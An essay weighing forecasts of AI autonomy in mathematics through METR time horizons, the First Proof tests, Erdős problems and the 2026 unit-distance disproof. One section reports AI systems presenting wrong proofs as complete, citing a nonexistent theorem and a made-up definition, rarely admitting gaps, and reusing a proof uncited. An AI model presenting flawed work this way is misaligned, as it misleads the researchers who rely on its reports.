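Scaling laws explain why companies keep investing, but they don't guarantee the pace of improvement. The evidence for that pace comes from recent progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic with access to internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research, and saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously slow progress over the next 12 months.

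METR also said that it had no confidence in that last conclusion, because its understanding of what might slow progress had changed several times during the work. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR on much of it.

Williamson's hypothesis is modest, and I think it is hard to reject.

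 A short timeline needs more than continued improvement, though. It also needs the improvement to stay fast for several years.

### The time-horizon calculation

To turn the trend into a date, Litt used METR's *time horizon*. Williamson cites the same measure, but only as a sign that the tasks models can complete are getting exponentially longer. METR asks how long each task in a collection takes a skilled person, and then how often a model succeeds at it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task at which a model should succeed half the time. The length refers to the person's hours. The model itself usually finishes several times faster. METR's curve can be written as

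*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction is 1/2.

Williamson thinks human time is a natural measure for mathematics, where a researcher may work on a problem on and off for decades. In February 2026 Litt started from a horizon of 6.5 hours that doubles every four months. At that rate, reaching a project of 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work, takes log₂(500/6.5), or about 6.27, doublings, which is 25 months. Reaching a project of 2,000 hours, about a working year, takes 8.27 doublings, or 33 months.

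The projections depend on how quickly time horizons double, and METR has published several estimates. When METR (2026) revised its collection of tasks in January, it estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the whole period since 2019 but only 89 days for models since 2024. Progress on other kinds of work can be much slower. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found a doubling time of around 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. Every projection in the table starts from a time horizon of 6.5 hours in February 2026.

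| Doubling time | 500-hour project | 2,000-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 18 months (August 2027) | 24 months (February 2028) |
| 4 months | 25 months (March 2028) | 33 months (November 2028) |
| 7 months | 44 months (October 2029) | 58 months (December 2030) |
| 20 months | 125 months (July 2036) | 165 months (November 2039) |

Nine months into this forecast, in November 2026, the horizon should have reached about 31 hours if it doubled every four months, or 16 hours if it doubled every seven. METR published new measurements on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, progress has been slightly faster than Litt assumed. If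 the horizon keeps doubling at that rate from 40 hours, it will reach 500 hours in December 2027 and 2,000 hours in July 2028.

The comparison is loose because METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for the new measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also note in the full title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

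### What the calculation leaves out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its 2025 comparison also included questions from mathematics contests, and found horizons and growth rates similar to those for software. But one of those contests gives students three hours for 15 questions, or about 12 minutes each, and METR estimated the time for each question instead of measuring it. Results on such short questions are weak evidence about a project that takes months.

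The collection also has too few long tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that it had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks thought to take eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. It considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. That month it also corrected a statistical mistake that had raised the horizons of recent models by as much as a quarter.

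These errors affect Litt's dates less than one might expect. If the true starting point in February was 20% lower, at 5.2 hours instead of 6.5, the forecast slips by a third of a doubling, or one to two months. Even if the horizon for research mathematics were 50 times shorter than for software, as METR found for some tasks that involve using a computer by sight, catching up would take between five and six extra doublings, or less than two years at four months each. A longer doubling time would delay the forecast far more, as the bottom row of the table shows. The important unknown is therefore how fast ability at research mathematics is growing, and contest questions and programming tasks give only indirect evidence about that.

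The shape of the curve is uncertain as well. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the same results, finds that four different growth curves fit the data about equally well. It also estimates when each curve would reach a horizon of 125 years. One gives a range of June 2031 to October 2033, and another gives July 2028 to March 2032.

The predicted date also depends on how reliable the model must be. A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon was a little over one hour. Closing that gap takes more than three doublings, so the predicted date for 80% reliability is at least a year later than for 50%.

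Mathematicians might not need an 80% success rate if a computer can check the proofs, because they can run the model again and keep whatever passes. This helps only when the failures are partly due to chance. METR found that, on tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

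A more basic difficulty is defining what it means for a research project to take 500 hours. METR points out that solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do them in parallel. Some mathematical projects might also split into short, separate problems once someone has found the right lemmas. A model might then be able to prove each lemma long before its time horizon reaches 500 hours, but someone would still have to find the lemmas, and that may take most of the time.

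For non-routine work, the number of hours a task takes may not be well defined. METR calculates the length of a timed task from the people who finished it and leaves out those who failed, mostly because they tended to fail for irrelevant reasons. That is sensible for a programming task. But if 50 mathematicians failed to solve an open problem over 30 years, and another then had the right idea and finished in a month, METR's method would count it as a one-month task. Nobody could have given that estimate in advance, and being able to give one is a sign that work is routine. A time horizon is therefore best understood as a measure of how much routine work a system can do.

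METR is cautious about this too. In a January 2026 note, one of the original study's main authors calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught" (METR, 2026). The tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects of that length involve other people. It isn't clear whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a person's three-year project independently or would need the feedback a manager normally gives.

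Progress on ordinary work has also been slower than the trend, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Real work is messier than a benchmark, but a precisely stated open problem is more like the benchmark in this respect. Naam's evidence therefore counts more against forecasts that AI will choose questions and build theories than against forecasts that it will find proofs.

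### Would a barrier have shown itself by now?

There is precedent for Litt's argument about obstacles. People have repeatedly named things that language models would never do, and models have gone on to do many of them. In July 2025, Litt listed what might stand between AI and good autonomous research, including long context (keeping track of a lot of material at once), long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He said some of these might soon be solved, or might have been already. Seven months later, he thought that any insurmountable obstacle would have shown up by then.

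The difficulty with this argument is that systems could improve at routine work for years without meeting a barrier that lay exactly between routine and non-routine work. In the chessboard puzzle, for example, someone who watched Stickel's program get faster on the 8 by 8 board would have had no reason to suspect that resolution meets a barrier on larger boards. Programs got past that barrier by using a richer language for proofs, and faster computers alone would not have been enough.

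That example supports both sides. Progress can be steady right up to a barrier, but the barrier may be specific to one method, so that changing the method removes it. There is a mathematical proof that resolution has such a barrier. No one has a comparable proof for language models, and there is too little theory of how they work to prove that they don't have one.

Unclear rewards now look like the most serious obstacle on Litt's list. Companies improve their models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a program can check the result, as with a numerical answer or a formal proof. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where the result may take years to judge. METR's November tests included some work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows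 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This pattern could reflect a barrier between checkable and uncheckable work, or it could mean that judgement is improving a year or two behind performance on checkable work. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025, and within 14 months it was clear that this low score did not reflect a barrier. One set of results can't distinguish between the two explanations, but a second set a year later might.

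The mathematical results are open to a similar dispute. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, sorts the AI results announced up to August into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. If he is right, the results don't rule out a barrier to inventing techniques. They would still count against a barrier to all non-routine work, because finding a connection that no specialist had at hand is also non-routine. Litt's argument is therefore stronger against some barriers than others, and weakest for the kinds of work that nobody can yet measure.

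### Hints and prodding

Litt's two examples of human help are quite different. Prodding means telling a model to check a step, try again or not give up. It takes a person's time but needs little mathematics, and scaffolds such as Rethlas already do much of it.

A one-sentence hint can contain the whole idea, as McCarthy's sentence about the chessboard did, so a hint's length is a poor measure of how hard it would be for the system to do without it. A better measure is how often the system would come up with the same hint by itself.

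Suppose a model can finish a proof once it has the right idea, and each attempt costs $50, which is within the range Tao gives for First Proof. If the model proposes the right idea once in 1,000 tries, a proof without a mathematician's hint will cost about $50,000 on average, which is expensive but possible for an important problem. If it proposes the idea once in a million tries, the average cost is about $50 million. As models improve, the right idea may become more likely and each attempt cheaper, so a proof that is too expensive without a hint one year could be affordable the next. But more attempts won't help if the model would never propose the idea.

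The calculation also assumes that a checker can pick out the one correct proof. If the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs, about ten bad proofs in 1,000 attempts will pass along with the correct one, and a mathematician has to sort them out. Formal proofs avoid this problem, provided the system can write one for every promising attempt. Hints about which question to ask or which definition to use can't be checked this way.

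In its January note, METR warns that on work that can be automated, a model that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure may take a person longer to fix.

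## Tests on lemmas and small open problems

In the first round of First Proof, in February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues set out to test what AI systems could do without an expert involved. They picked ten questions with proofs of about five pages or less, posted encrypted answers online, and invited anyone to try the questions before they released the key on 13 February. The rules required every mathematical idea to come from the AI system, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, but the organisers had no way to enforce this because a finished proof rarely shows how much help its author had.

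They had already tried the questions on the best public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, without any follow-up prompts. The models produced confidently worded proofs of all ten, two of which were correct.

The companies' own attempts went better. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an unreleased model on all ten questions, at least a couple of which had been open for years before their authors solved them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, listed six answers as probably correct (2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). OpenAI later withdrew its answer to question 2, which left five. Google DeepMind listed six for its agent Aletheia (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10), though experts disagreed about question 8. Across all attempts, between six and eight of the ten questions received a correct proof.

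None of these counts cleanly measures how much the AI did on its own. OpenAI's staff worked alongside mathematicians who knew the fields, and Pachocki admitted that the method used in this week-long side project "leaves a lot to be desired". Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the organisers found some submissions almost impossible to check, and in some cases could not tell how much people had guided the system.

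Problem 6, which concerns networks of points joined by lines, shows why this matters. Each point gets a number, and each line gets the square of the difference between the numbers at its ends. A set of points is *ε-light* if, whatever numbers the points get, the lines inside the set contribute at most a fraction ε of the total over all lines. In a network of 100 points where every two are joined, a set is 1/10-light exactly when it has at most ten points. The question is whether there is a positive constant *c* such that every network of *n* points has an ε-light set of at least *cεn* points. In one attempt, the prompt supplied the method of proof. A system given such a prompt is in the position of McCarthy's veterinarian, even if nobody edits the proof afterwards.

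### Exam conditions in June

The organisers ran all the tests themselves in the second round. Each system received ten new problems in one file and had 24 hours to return its answers, with nobody to prompt it. It could use only models that were publicly available on 28 May 2026. Four systems took part: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and scaffolds from academic teams in Zurich and Aarhus (ProofCouncil), at UCLA (Moonshot) and at Princeton (Momus).

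The way the problems were chosen made the test harder for the models. Abouzaid and colleagues asked contributors for results that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. The contributors then gave their problems to several strong models for up to 30 minutes each, and no model solved any of the ten used in the test. The organisers also dropped two candidate problems because the answers followed quickly from published work.

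Referees passed a proof with a gap if they would trust a specialist to repair it and would not need to check the repair themselves. They counted such a repair as a minor revision rather than a major one. They also passed any correct proof, however badly it was written.

Of 39 answers, 17 passed: six from ProofCouncil, five each from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Moonshot, and one from Momus. ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service. The organisers thought it would plausibly have passed that one too, so Scientific American gave the best score as six or seven.

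The contributors also wrote statements about how hard their problems had been, before anyone tested the systems.

| Problem | Difficulty, according to its contributors | Passes | Cheapest pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | several days | 3 of 4 | $13 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | fairly quick for a good graduate student who knows an earlier proof, perhaps years otherwise | 3 of 4 | $12 |
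| 3. Discrete probability | hard to judge; needs a nice idea and wide knowledge | 1 of 4 | $712 |
| 4. Metric geometry | two weeks at a third of working time | 0 of 4 | none |
| 5. Stochastic equations | four to five weeks for three people | 1 of 4 | $313 |
| 6. Lattice theory | four to five months for two people | 2 of 3 | $11 |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | a few hours | 4 of 4 | $13 |
| 8. Matroids | within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 of 4 | none |
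| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | not long once one knows the trick | 3 of 4 | $8 |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 | none |

The time mathematicians had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. Problem 6 had occupied two mathematicians for months, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro proved it for $11. Problem 4 had taken Larry Guth of MIT the equivalent of three or four full days. ProofCouncil failed to solve it at a cost of $951, more than it spent on any other problem.

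Part of the explanation is that the two mathematicians behind problem 6 were working on a larger conjecture during those months. They realised that they could prove the stronger result only in their second attempt, in 2023. Their time therefore includes finding the lemma, whereas the systems started from the exact statement.

### Wrong proofs presented as right

Among the 22 answers that failed, referees repeatedly found some that covered the routine parts in meticulous detail and then hurried through the hardest step, sometimes merely mentioning "standard arguments". On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro derived the result in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's papers. The paper contains no such theorem, and the supposed theorem was essentially the problem itself. On problem 10, Momus used a made-up definition and cited a paper older than the general concept the paper was supposed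 to define.

Other errors were less obvious. In problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro applied a published result that holds *almost everywhere*, meaning with exceptions that are negligible in total, as though it held everywhere. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in those exceptions. The referees said a non-expert would have trouble finding the mistake.

Correct answers also had problems. Richard Schwartz, who contributed problem 2, had adapted it from his own theorem about paper Möbius bands. All three passing answers followed his published proof. Two reused even his labels for points without citing the proof, and the third cited it only as background to a different part. If a human author had done this, a journal would have treated it as plagiarism. ProofCouncil did add a construction, made from six triangles, that surprised the referees. None of the answers included a diagram, though readers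 in this subject depend on them.

The most serious fault for a mathematician who wants to use such a system is that its text doesn't indicate whether the proof is sound. In their summaries of the 22 failures, the editors mention only about five in which the system admitted its proof was incomplete. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had five answers right and five wrong, and the editors mention no warning in any of the wrong ones. OpenAI's prompt may have made this worse, since it included an instruction not to return until the model had a complete proof.

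The second round produced far more trustworthy numbers than February's but found most of the same faults. A confident proof from a leading public model was right two times in ten in February and five times in ten in the second round, so an expert still had to check every line. Some systems can withhold weak answers. In February, Aletheia returned no solution for the four problems missing from Google DeepMind's list, so readers didn't have to check four doubtful proofs.

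### The October round

The third round rewarded this kind of restraint. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that referees scored each answer's correctness from −1 to 1, with 0 for no answer, and that a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. The problems' human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long.

First Proof (2026) announced the results on 14 October. ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten problems correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with one prompt per problem, answered seven. Every problem was solved by at least one system. Of the other scaffolds, MerLean answered four correctly and Humanize none. Siege, an Anthropic scaffold that runs on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted only five answers, of which three were correct. Withholding answers to half the problems therefore did not make the answers it submitted reliable,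 although five are too few to judge by.

The cost per correct answer fell from about $23 in June, when ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's run cost $117, to about $5 with Astra, whose run cost $36. ProofCouncil, which used Astra as its main model, cost $1,888 to run and got two more answers right than Astra did alone, at an extra cost of over $900 each.

A scaffold doesn't always help. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as one of the two models inside MerLean, yet MerLean solved three fewer problems than Astra did with a single prompt. Humanize ran on Kimi K3, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Every answer it submitted had major errors, and reviewers generally rated it below GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of the previous December. The October scores therefore describe what a few companies' models can do, and mathematicians without access to them would have had a very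 different experience.

First Proof says that OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems than in June, counting the answer ProofCouncil lost to the service errors. The increase is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because each round had only ten problems and the problems were different. If a system had a 60% chance of solving each problem in both rounds, its score would still rise by two or more about one time in four. The fall in price is harder to attribute to chance.

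The answers' writing improved less than their correctness. Only four of Astra's ten answers had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for exposition.

### The Erdős problems

First Proof's problems all had answers already. The longest record of tests on problems without known answers is for those of Paul Erdős, who posed more than a thousand. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website, where he marks a problem "open" if he knows of no solution, even though one may exist.

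In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that the model had found papers he didn't know about, in which other people had already solved the problems. Weil deleted his post. The episode is evidence that GPT-5 can find forgotten papers, which is useful to mathematicians, but not that it can prove new results.

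Real solutions followed within months, including the ones from GPT-5.2 Pro in January. By May, other mathematicians were telling Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who works in combinatorics, that a model had a good chance of solving a problem if there was an easy argument that people had missed. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) adds that the cleverer-looking arguments often turn out to have precedents, and that much perfectly good human mathematics combines known results and techniques.

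Success rates were low when researchers counted every attempt. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 of the Erdős problems marked open. The system's own checker let through 212 answers, and mathematicians could grade 200 of them. They found 137 wrong. Another 50 were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős could not have intended. The remaining 13, under 2% of the 700, correctly answered the intended question, but most of those problems turned out to have solutions in the literature. Google DeepMind concluded that these problems had stayed open because of obscurity rather than difficulty.

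That rate is for one system at the end of 2025, and later models are much stronger. A current rate is hard to work out from Bloom's site. Tao says that the site has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, but that no expert has volunteered to check a substantial number of them. Some of the people who submitted the proofs say they are not qualified to check them.

One remedy is to choose the problems before running the models. FrontierMath Erdős, from Epoch, is a fixed set of 68 open Erdős problems with a fixed budget for attempts, so failures count as well as successes. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) draws problems at random from OpenConjecture, a collection of mathematicians' conjectures. A random sample should contain mostly unglamorous problems, which are closer to a mathematician's ordinary work than famous ones.

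Epoch's FrontierMath Open Problems is a smaller collection of problems that nobody had solved, each with a program that can check a proposed answer. In March 2026 two people used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve one of them, a question about *hypergraphs* (networks in which a single link can join more than two points). Several other models then solved it too. Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, had wondered whether the approach in the first solution might work but thought the details would be hard to work out. Such a problem is close to what Litt meant by "involved but routine for experts", although Brian did not know that the approach would work.

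### Gowers's experiment

In late April or early May 2026, Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro a few open questions from a paper by Mel Nathanson. Such questions fall between lemmas and famous problems. Papers in combinatorics often introduce a new quantity and end with a list of questions the author has not had time to think about. Some are fairly easy, so supervisors give them to new doctoral students.

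They concern *sumsets*. The sumset of a set of whole numbers contains every sum of two members, including each member plus itself. The set {0, 1, 2} has the sumset {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, with five members, and {0, 1, 3} has {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6}, with six. A set of *k* numbers has a sumset of between 2*k* − 1 and *k*(*k* + 1)/2 members, and every size in that range is possible. Nathanson had proved that one can achieve each size with numbers from 0 to 2^*k* − 1, and asked whether smaller numbers would do. For *k* = 20, his upper limit is 1,048,575.

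After 17 minutes, ChatGPT found a construction in which the limit grows only like *k*², the best possible rate. Nathanson's construction uses powers of 2, in effect because their pairwise sums are all different. The model replaced them with a well-known kind of set that has the same property but whose numbers are much closer together. Gowers points out that this swap is obvious only after one rewrites Nathanson's argument in a different form, and he could not tell whether the model had done that.

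The harder question was about adding *h* numbers at a time instead of two. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had proved a result that implies a limit that grows exponentially with *k*. ChatGPT first lowered this limit somewhat, in what Rajagopal calls a routine modification of his work. When asked to go further, it lowered the limit to a fixed power of *k* for each *h*.

Rajagopal's construction uses series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, where each number is four times the one before. A series of 20 such numbers ends above 274 billion. His proof relies on the fourfold relations between neighbours and on the sums having few other coincidences. The model kept the relations without the long chain by taking numbers *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ and so on from a known type of set whose sums have almost no coincidences, and pairing each *u* with 4*u*. This gives about half as many fourfold relations, but they are enough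 for the proof, and the numbers stay far smaller as the set grows.

Rajagopal considers the idea original and says he would have been very proud to find it after a week or two. The model's three working sessions on the problem lasted 39 minutes in total, and writing up the results took another 79 minutes. Apart from that idea, its proof closely follows his. A large gap remains between the new upper limit, which is of the order of *k* to the power 10*h*³, and the best known lower limit, which is of the order of *k*^*h*.

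Gowers says he supplied no mathematics. But Rajagopal recounts asking the model, through Gowers, whether there were sets that behaved like his series while containing much smaller numbers. Rajagopal did not know the answer, so he was not hinting at a construction. But his question identified the part of a long proof that needed replacing, which is part of the work of finding a lemma. The model might have reached the same question by itself, since it had speculated about how to get a better limit.

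Gowers judged the result to be worth "a perfectly reasonable chapter" of a PhD thesis in combinatorics, though not an amazing one because it depended so heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. In *A paradigm shift in mathematics*, Häggström considers it very close to a milestone he had proposed in March 2023, an AI system that could independently write a passable dissertation in mathematics. The comparison is generous because writing a dissertation also involves finding the problems, and here Nathanson had asked the questions and Rajagopal had built the framework. Gowers is unsure how far his finding applies outside combinatorics. In some other fields, a mathematician starts from a set of related ideas instead of a question and has to judge which of many observations are interesting.

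### Was any of it non-routine?

By October the best system could prove most of the lemmas that specialists had selected as hard, for at most a few hundred dollars each, as long as an expert checked the result. This is strong evidence that AI can do routine work, and it is stronger than the record on Erdős problems because it includes the failures.

Some of the June problems also look non-routine by the definition used here. Problem 5 is whether an equation for heat, with random noise and an extra push wherever the temperature is exactly zero, can settle into more than one long-run pattern. Jonathan Mattingly, one of its three contributors, said that solving it had required the right mix of people, because some had the idea for the main proof and others knew how to obtain the estimates it needed. No single specialist on the team had both, yet ProofCouncil proved the result for $313, by a different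 route and with a stronger intermediate step. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless.

The system had one advantage that the contributors lacked. Its proof relies on Khoa Lê's stochastic sewing lemma, and the problem's text cited a paper that Lê had co-written. Anyone who followed that reference would have had a good reason to look at his methods. The proof remains the best evidence from June that a system can connect two specialisms, although the problem's text already contained part of the connection.

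Problem 3 gave a more mixed result. Suppose that several people have votes whose weights add up to 1, and each independently votes yes with probability *p*. For which *p* is the probability at least *p* that the yes votes carry at least a share *p* of the weight? This condition fails at *p* = 0.4. With three equal voters, a share of 0.4 requires two yes votes, and the probability of at least two is only 0.352. The contributors' main idea was to connect the question with a conjecture from the 1980s about sums of numbers, after which a known partial result settled all *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil reached a slightly restated form of that conjecture but did not identify it as such. It still proved the cases *p* = 2/*k* for *k* of at least 6, which appears to be a new result.

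On problem 4, ProofCouncil found some of the ideas in Guth's solution and labelled its own proof incomplete. According to a referee, the missing idea was the most novel one. This result is consistent with a barrier to new ideas, but also with an ordinary failure on a hard problem. In the October round, at least one system solved each problem, but problem 4 wasn't included.

As with FrontierMath's Tier 4, even a perfect score on First Proof would leave the question open, because mathematicians had already solved every problem. First Proof also guarantees that a fairly short solution exists, and many of its problems begin with "prove that", which reveals that the statement is true. Mathematicians normally have neither piece of information. The contributors of problem 7 spent two to three hours trying to prove a false statement before looking for a counterexample, which they found immediately.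 With an open problem, the same mistake can last for years, and there may be no short proof.

Failures on open problems are also hard to interpret. When a model uses up its budget on an Erdős problem without solving it, the model may be unable to produce the idea needed, or it may have produced it with ten times the money.

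## Two counterexamples of 2026: unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture

In May 2026, a model at OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points. In July, a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps, was false, and thanked the company's model Claude Fable 5 for its work on the problem. Both problems had been open for about 80 years or more. Unlike the First Proof problems, neither was known in advance to have a short answer. Most people who had worked on the conjectures expected them to be true.

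### Pairs of points at distance one

The unit distance problem asks for the largest possible number of pairs exactly 1 apart among *n* points in a plane. Seven points at the corners and centre of a regular hexagon with sides of length 1 give 12 pairs, six along the sides and six between the centre and the corners. A row of *n* points spaced 1 apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n* when *n* is large.

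Erdős did better with the same grid by counting pairs of points a longer distance apart. A point well inside the grid has 4 neighbours at distance 1, but 8 at distance √5, 16 at √65 and 32 at √1,105. Shrinking the whole grid then turns the chosen distance into 1. The numbers under the square roots are 5, 5 × 13 and 5 × 13 × 17, and each new prime factor that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number of neighbours.

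Complex numbers explain the doubling. The point (*a*, *b*) stands for *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Some primes split into two mirror-image factors, for example 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Taking one factor from each pair gives (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i* or (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*, both at distance √65 from zero. With *t* such primes there are 2^*t* products, and rotating each by quarter turns gives four times as many points.

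But larger primes need a larger grid, so the gain is modest. Erdős got about *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*) pairs for some constant *c*, and the extra exponent shrinks to zero because log log *n* grows without limit. In 1946 he conjectured that no arrangement does much better, with the count always at most *n*^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is of order *n*^(4/3). In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao points out that this limit is exact if a parabola replaces the unit circle, so any proof that lowers it must use a property of circles that parabolas lack.

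### More choices from each prime

The new construction replaces the numbers *a* + *bi* with larger systems called *number fields*. Adding √3, for example, gives numbers of the form *a* + *bi* + *c*√3 + *di*√3. Four whole numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, specify each of these, and the field has *degree* 4. The Gaussian integers *a* + *bi* that Erdős used come from a field of degree 2.

Numbers of this larger kind are still points in the plane, but any disc contains infinitely many of them. To get a finite set, one pairs each number with its twin, in which −√3 replaces √3, and keeps the number only if both are of limited size. Each pair is a point in four-dimensional space, where the pairs form a regular lattice, so only finitely many are within the size limit. Dropping the twins then leaves *n* points in the plane.

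Suppose *w* is a lattice point whose size is exactly 1 in both versions. Adding *w* to a point of the region usually gives another point of the region, and the two points are 1 apart in the plane. The number of such pairs is therefore *n* times the number of possible *w*, up to a constant factor.

As in the grid, these come from primes. In a field of degree *D* a suitable prime can break into *D* factors, which form *D*/2 mirror-image pairs, so it offers *D*/2 choices instead of one. If there are *t* primes of size about *T*, there are 2^(*Dt*/2) choices, and the region needs about *n* = *T*^(*Dt*/2) points. In Tao's rough calculation this gives

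number of pairs ≈ *n* × 2^(*Dt*/2) = *n*^(1 + log 2/log *T*)

Erdős kept *D* at 2 and used more and more primes. The primes had to get larger, so *T* grew and the gain in the exponent disappeared. OpenAI's model kept the set of primes fixed and let the degree grow, so *T* does not change and the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

The calculation leaves out a serious difficulty. In most number fields, factorisation into primes is not unique, and a choice of factors may not multiply out to any number in the field. The choices fall into a finite number of classes, called the field's *class number*. Any two choices in the same class differ by a factor that is a number in the field. If there are a million choices and 1,000 classes, some class contains at least 1,000 choices, which is enough for the argument. The argument therefore still works if the class number grows more slowly than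 the number of choices.

That requires an infinite sequence of fields of rising degree in which the class number does not grow too fast and the chosen primes always split completely. Algebraic number theorists already had such sequences. Golod and Shafarevich had built infinite towers of suitable fields, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to make even infinitely many primes split this way in them.

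### The model's proof and what people did with it

According to OpenAI (2026), the system was a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proofs. Lijie Chen ran it for OpenAI on a collection of Erdős problems, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. Nine outside mathematicians then wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), with a simplified proof and a signed comment from each of them. They say that the model produced the mathematics in one go and that people afterwards improved the writing using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By their account the result is autonomous, though only OpenAI saw the run.

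The company published an abridged record of the model's working. In most of it, the model tries to build a counterexample, although nearly everyone believed the conjecture. At one point it wrote that the best arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, which would be a possible source of counterexamples, and added, "Number fields deserve a closer look." The number theorist Arul Shankar, one of the nine, says the model moved quickly through ideas from many areas until it reached the crucial one, then worked methodically.

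Its proof was correct but more complicated than necessary. The model had used many primes and balanced their number against the complexity of the fields. Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, saw that a single prime was enough if one used high powers of its factors. Victor Wang suggested replacing the model's towers of cubic fields with towers built from square roots. The resulting proof takes a few pages. In the worked example of Alon and colleagues, the prime is 101 and the count exceeds *n* to the power 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This refutes Erdős's conjecture because the extra 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the exponent does not shrink as *n* grows.

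*An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised the exponent to 1.014 within days by tightening every step. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) describes an independent calculation by Tseng that reached 1.0316, and by early July the record was about 1.0358. But if we take the formulas at face value with *c* = log 2, the old grid still gives more unit distances until *n* has roughly 100 million digits. Computer experiments with arrangements of points were therefore unlikely to cast doubt on the conjecture.

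Anthropic's model Mythos later helped find a simpler construction that combines the two approaches by increasing both the degree and the number of primes. It needs only the square roots of ordinary primes, and its extra exponent is *c*/log log log *n*, which still tends to zero but more slowly than in the grid. Tao can easily imagine that somebody might have discovered this version first, as a reasonably natural change to Erdős's grid, and then improved it to OpenAI's. A Lean proof on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, checks another elementary version, by Levent Alpöge. That version contradicts the exact formula that Erdős conjectured in 1946 but doesn't establish OpenAI's stronger result.

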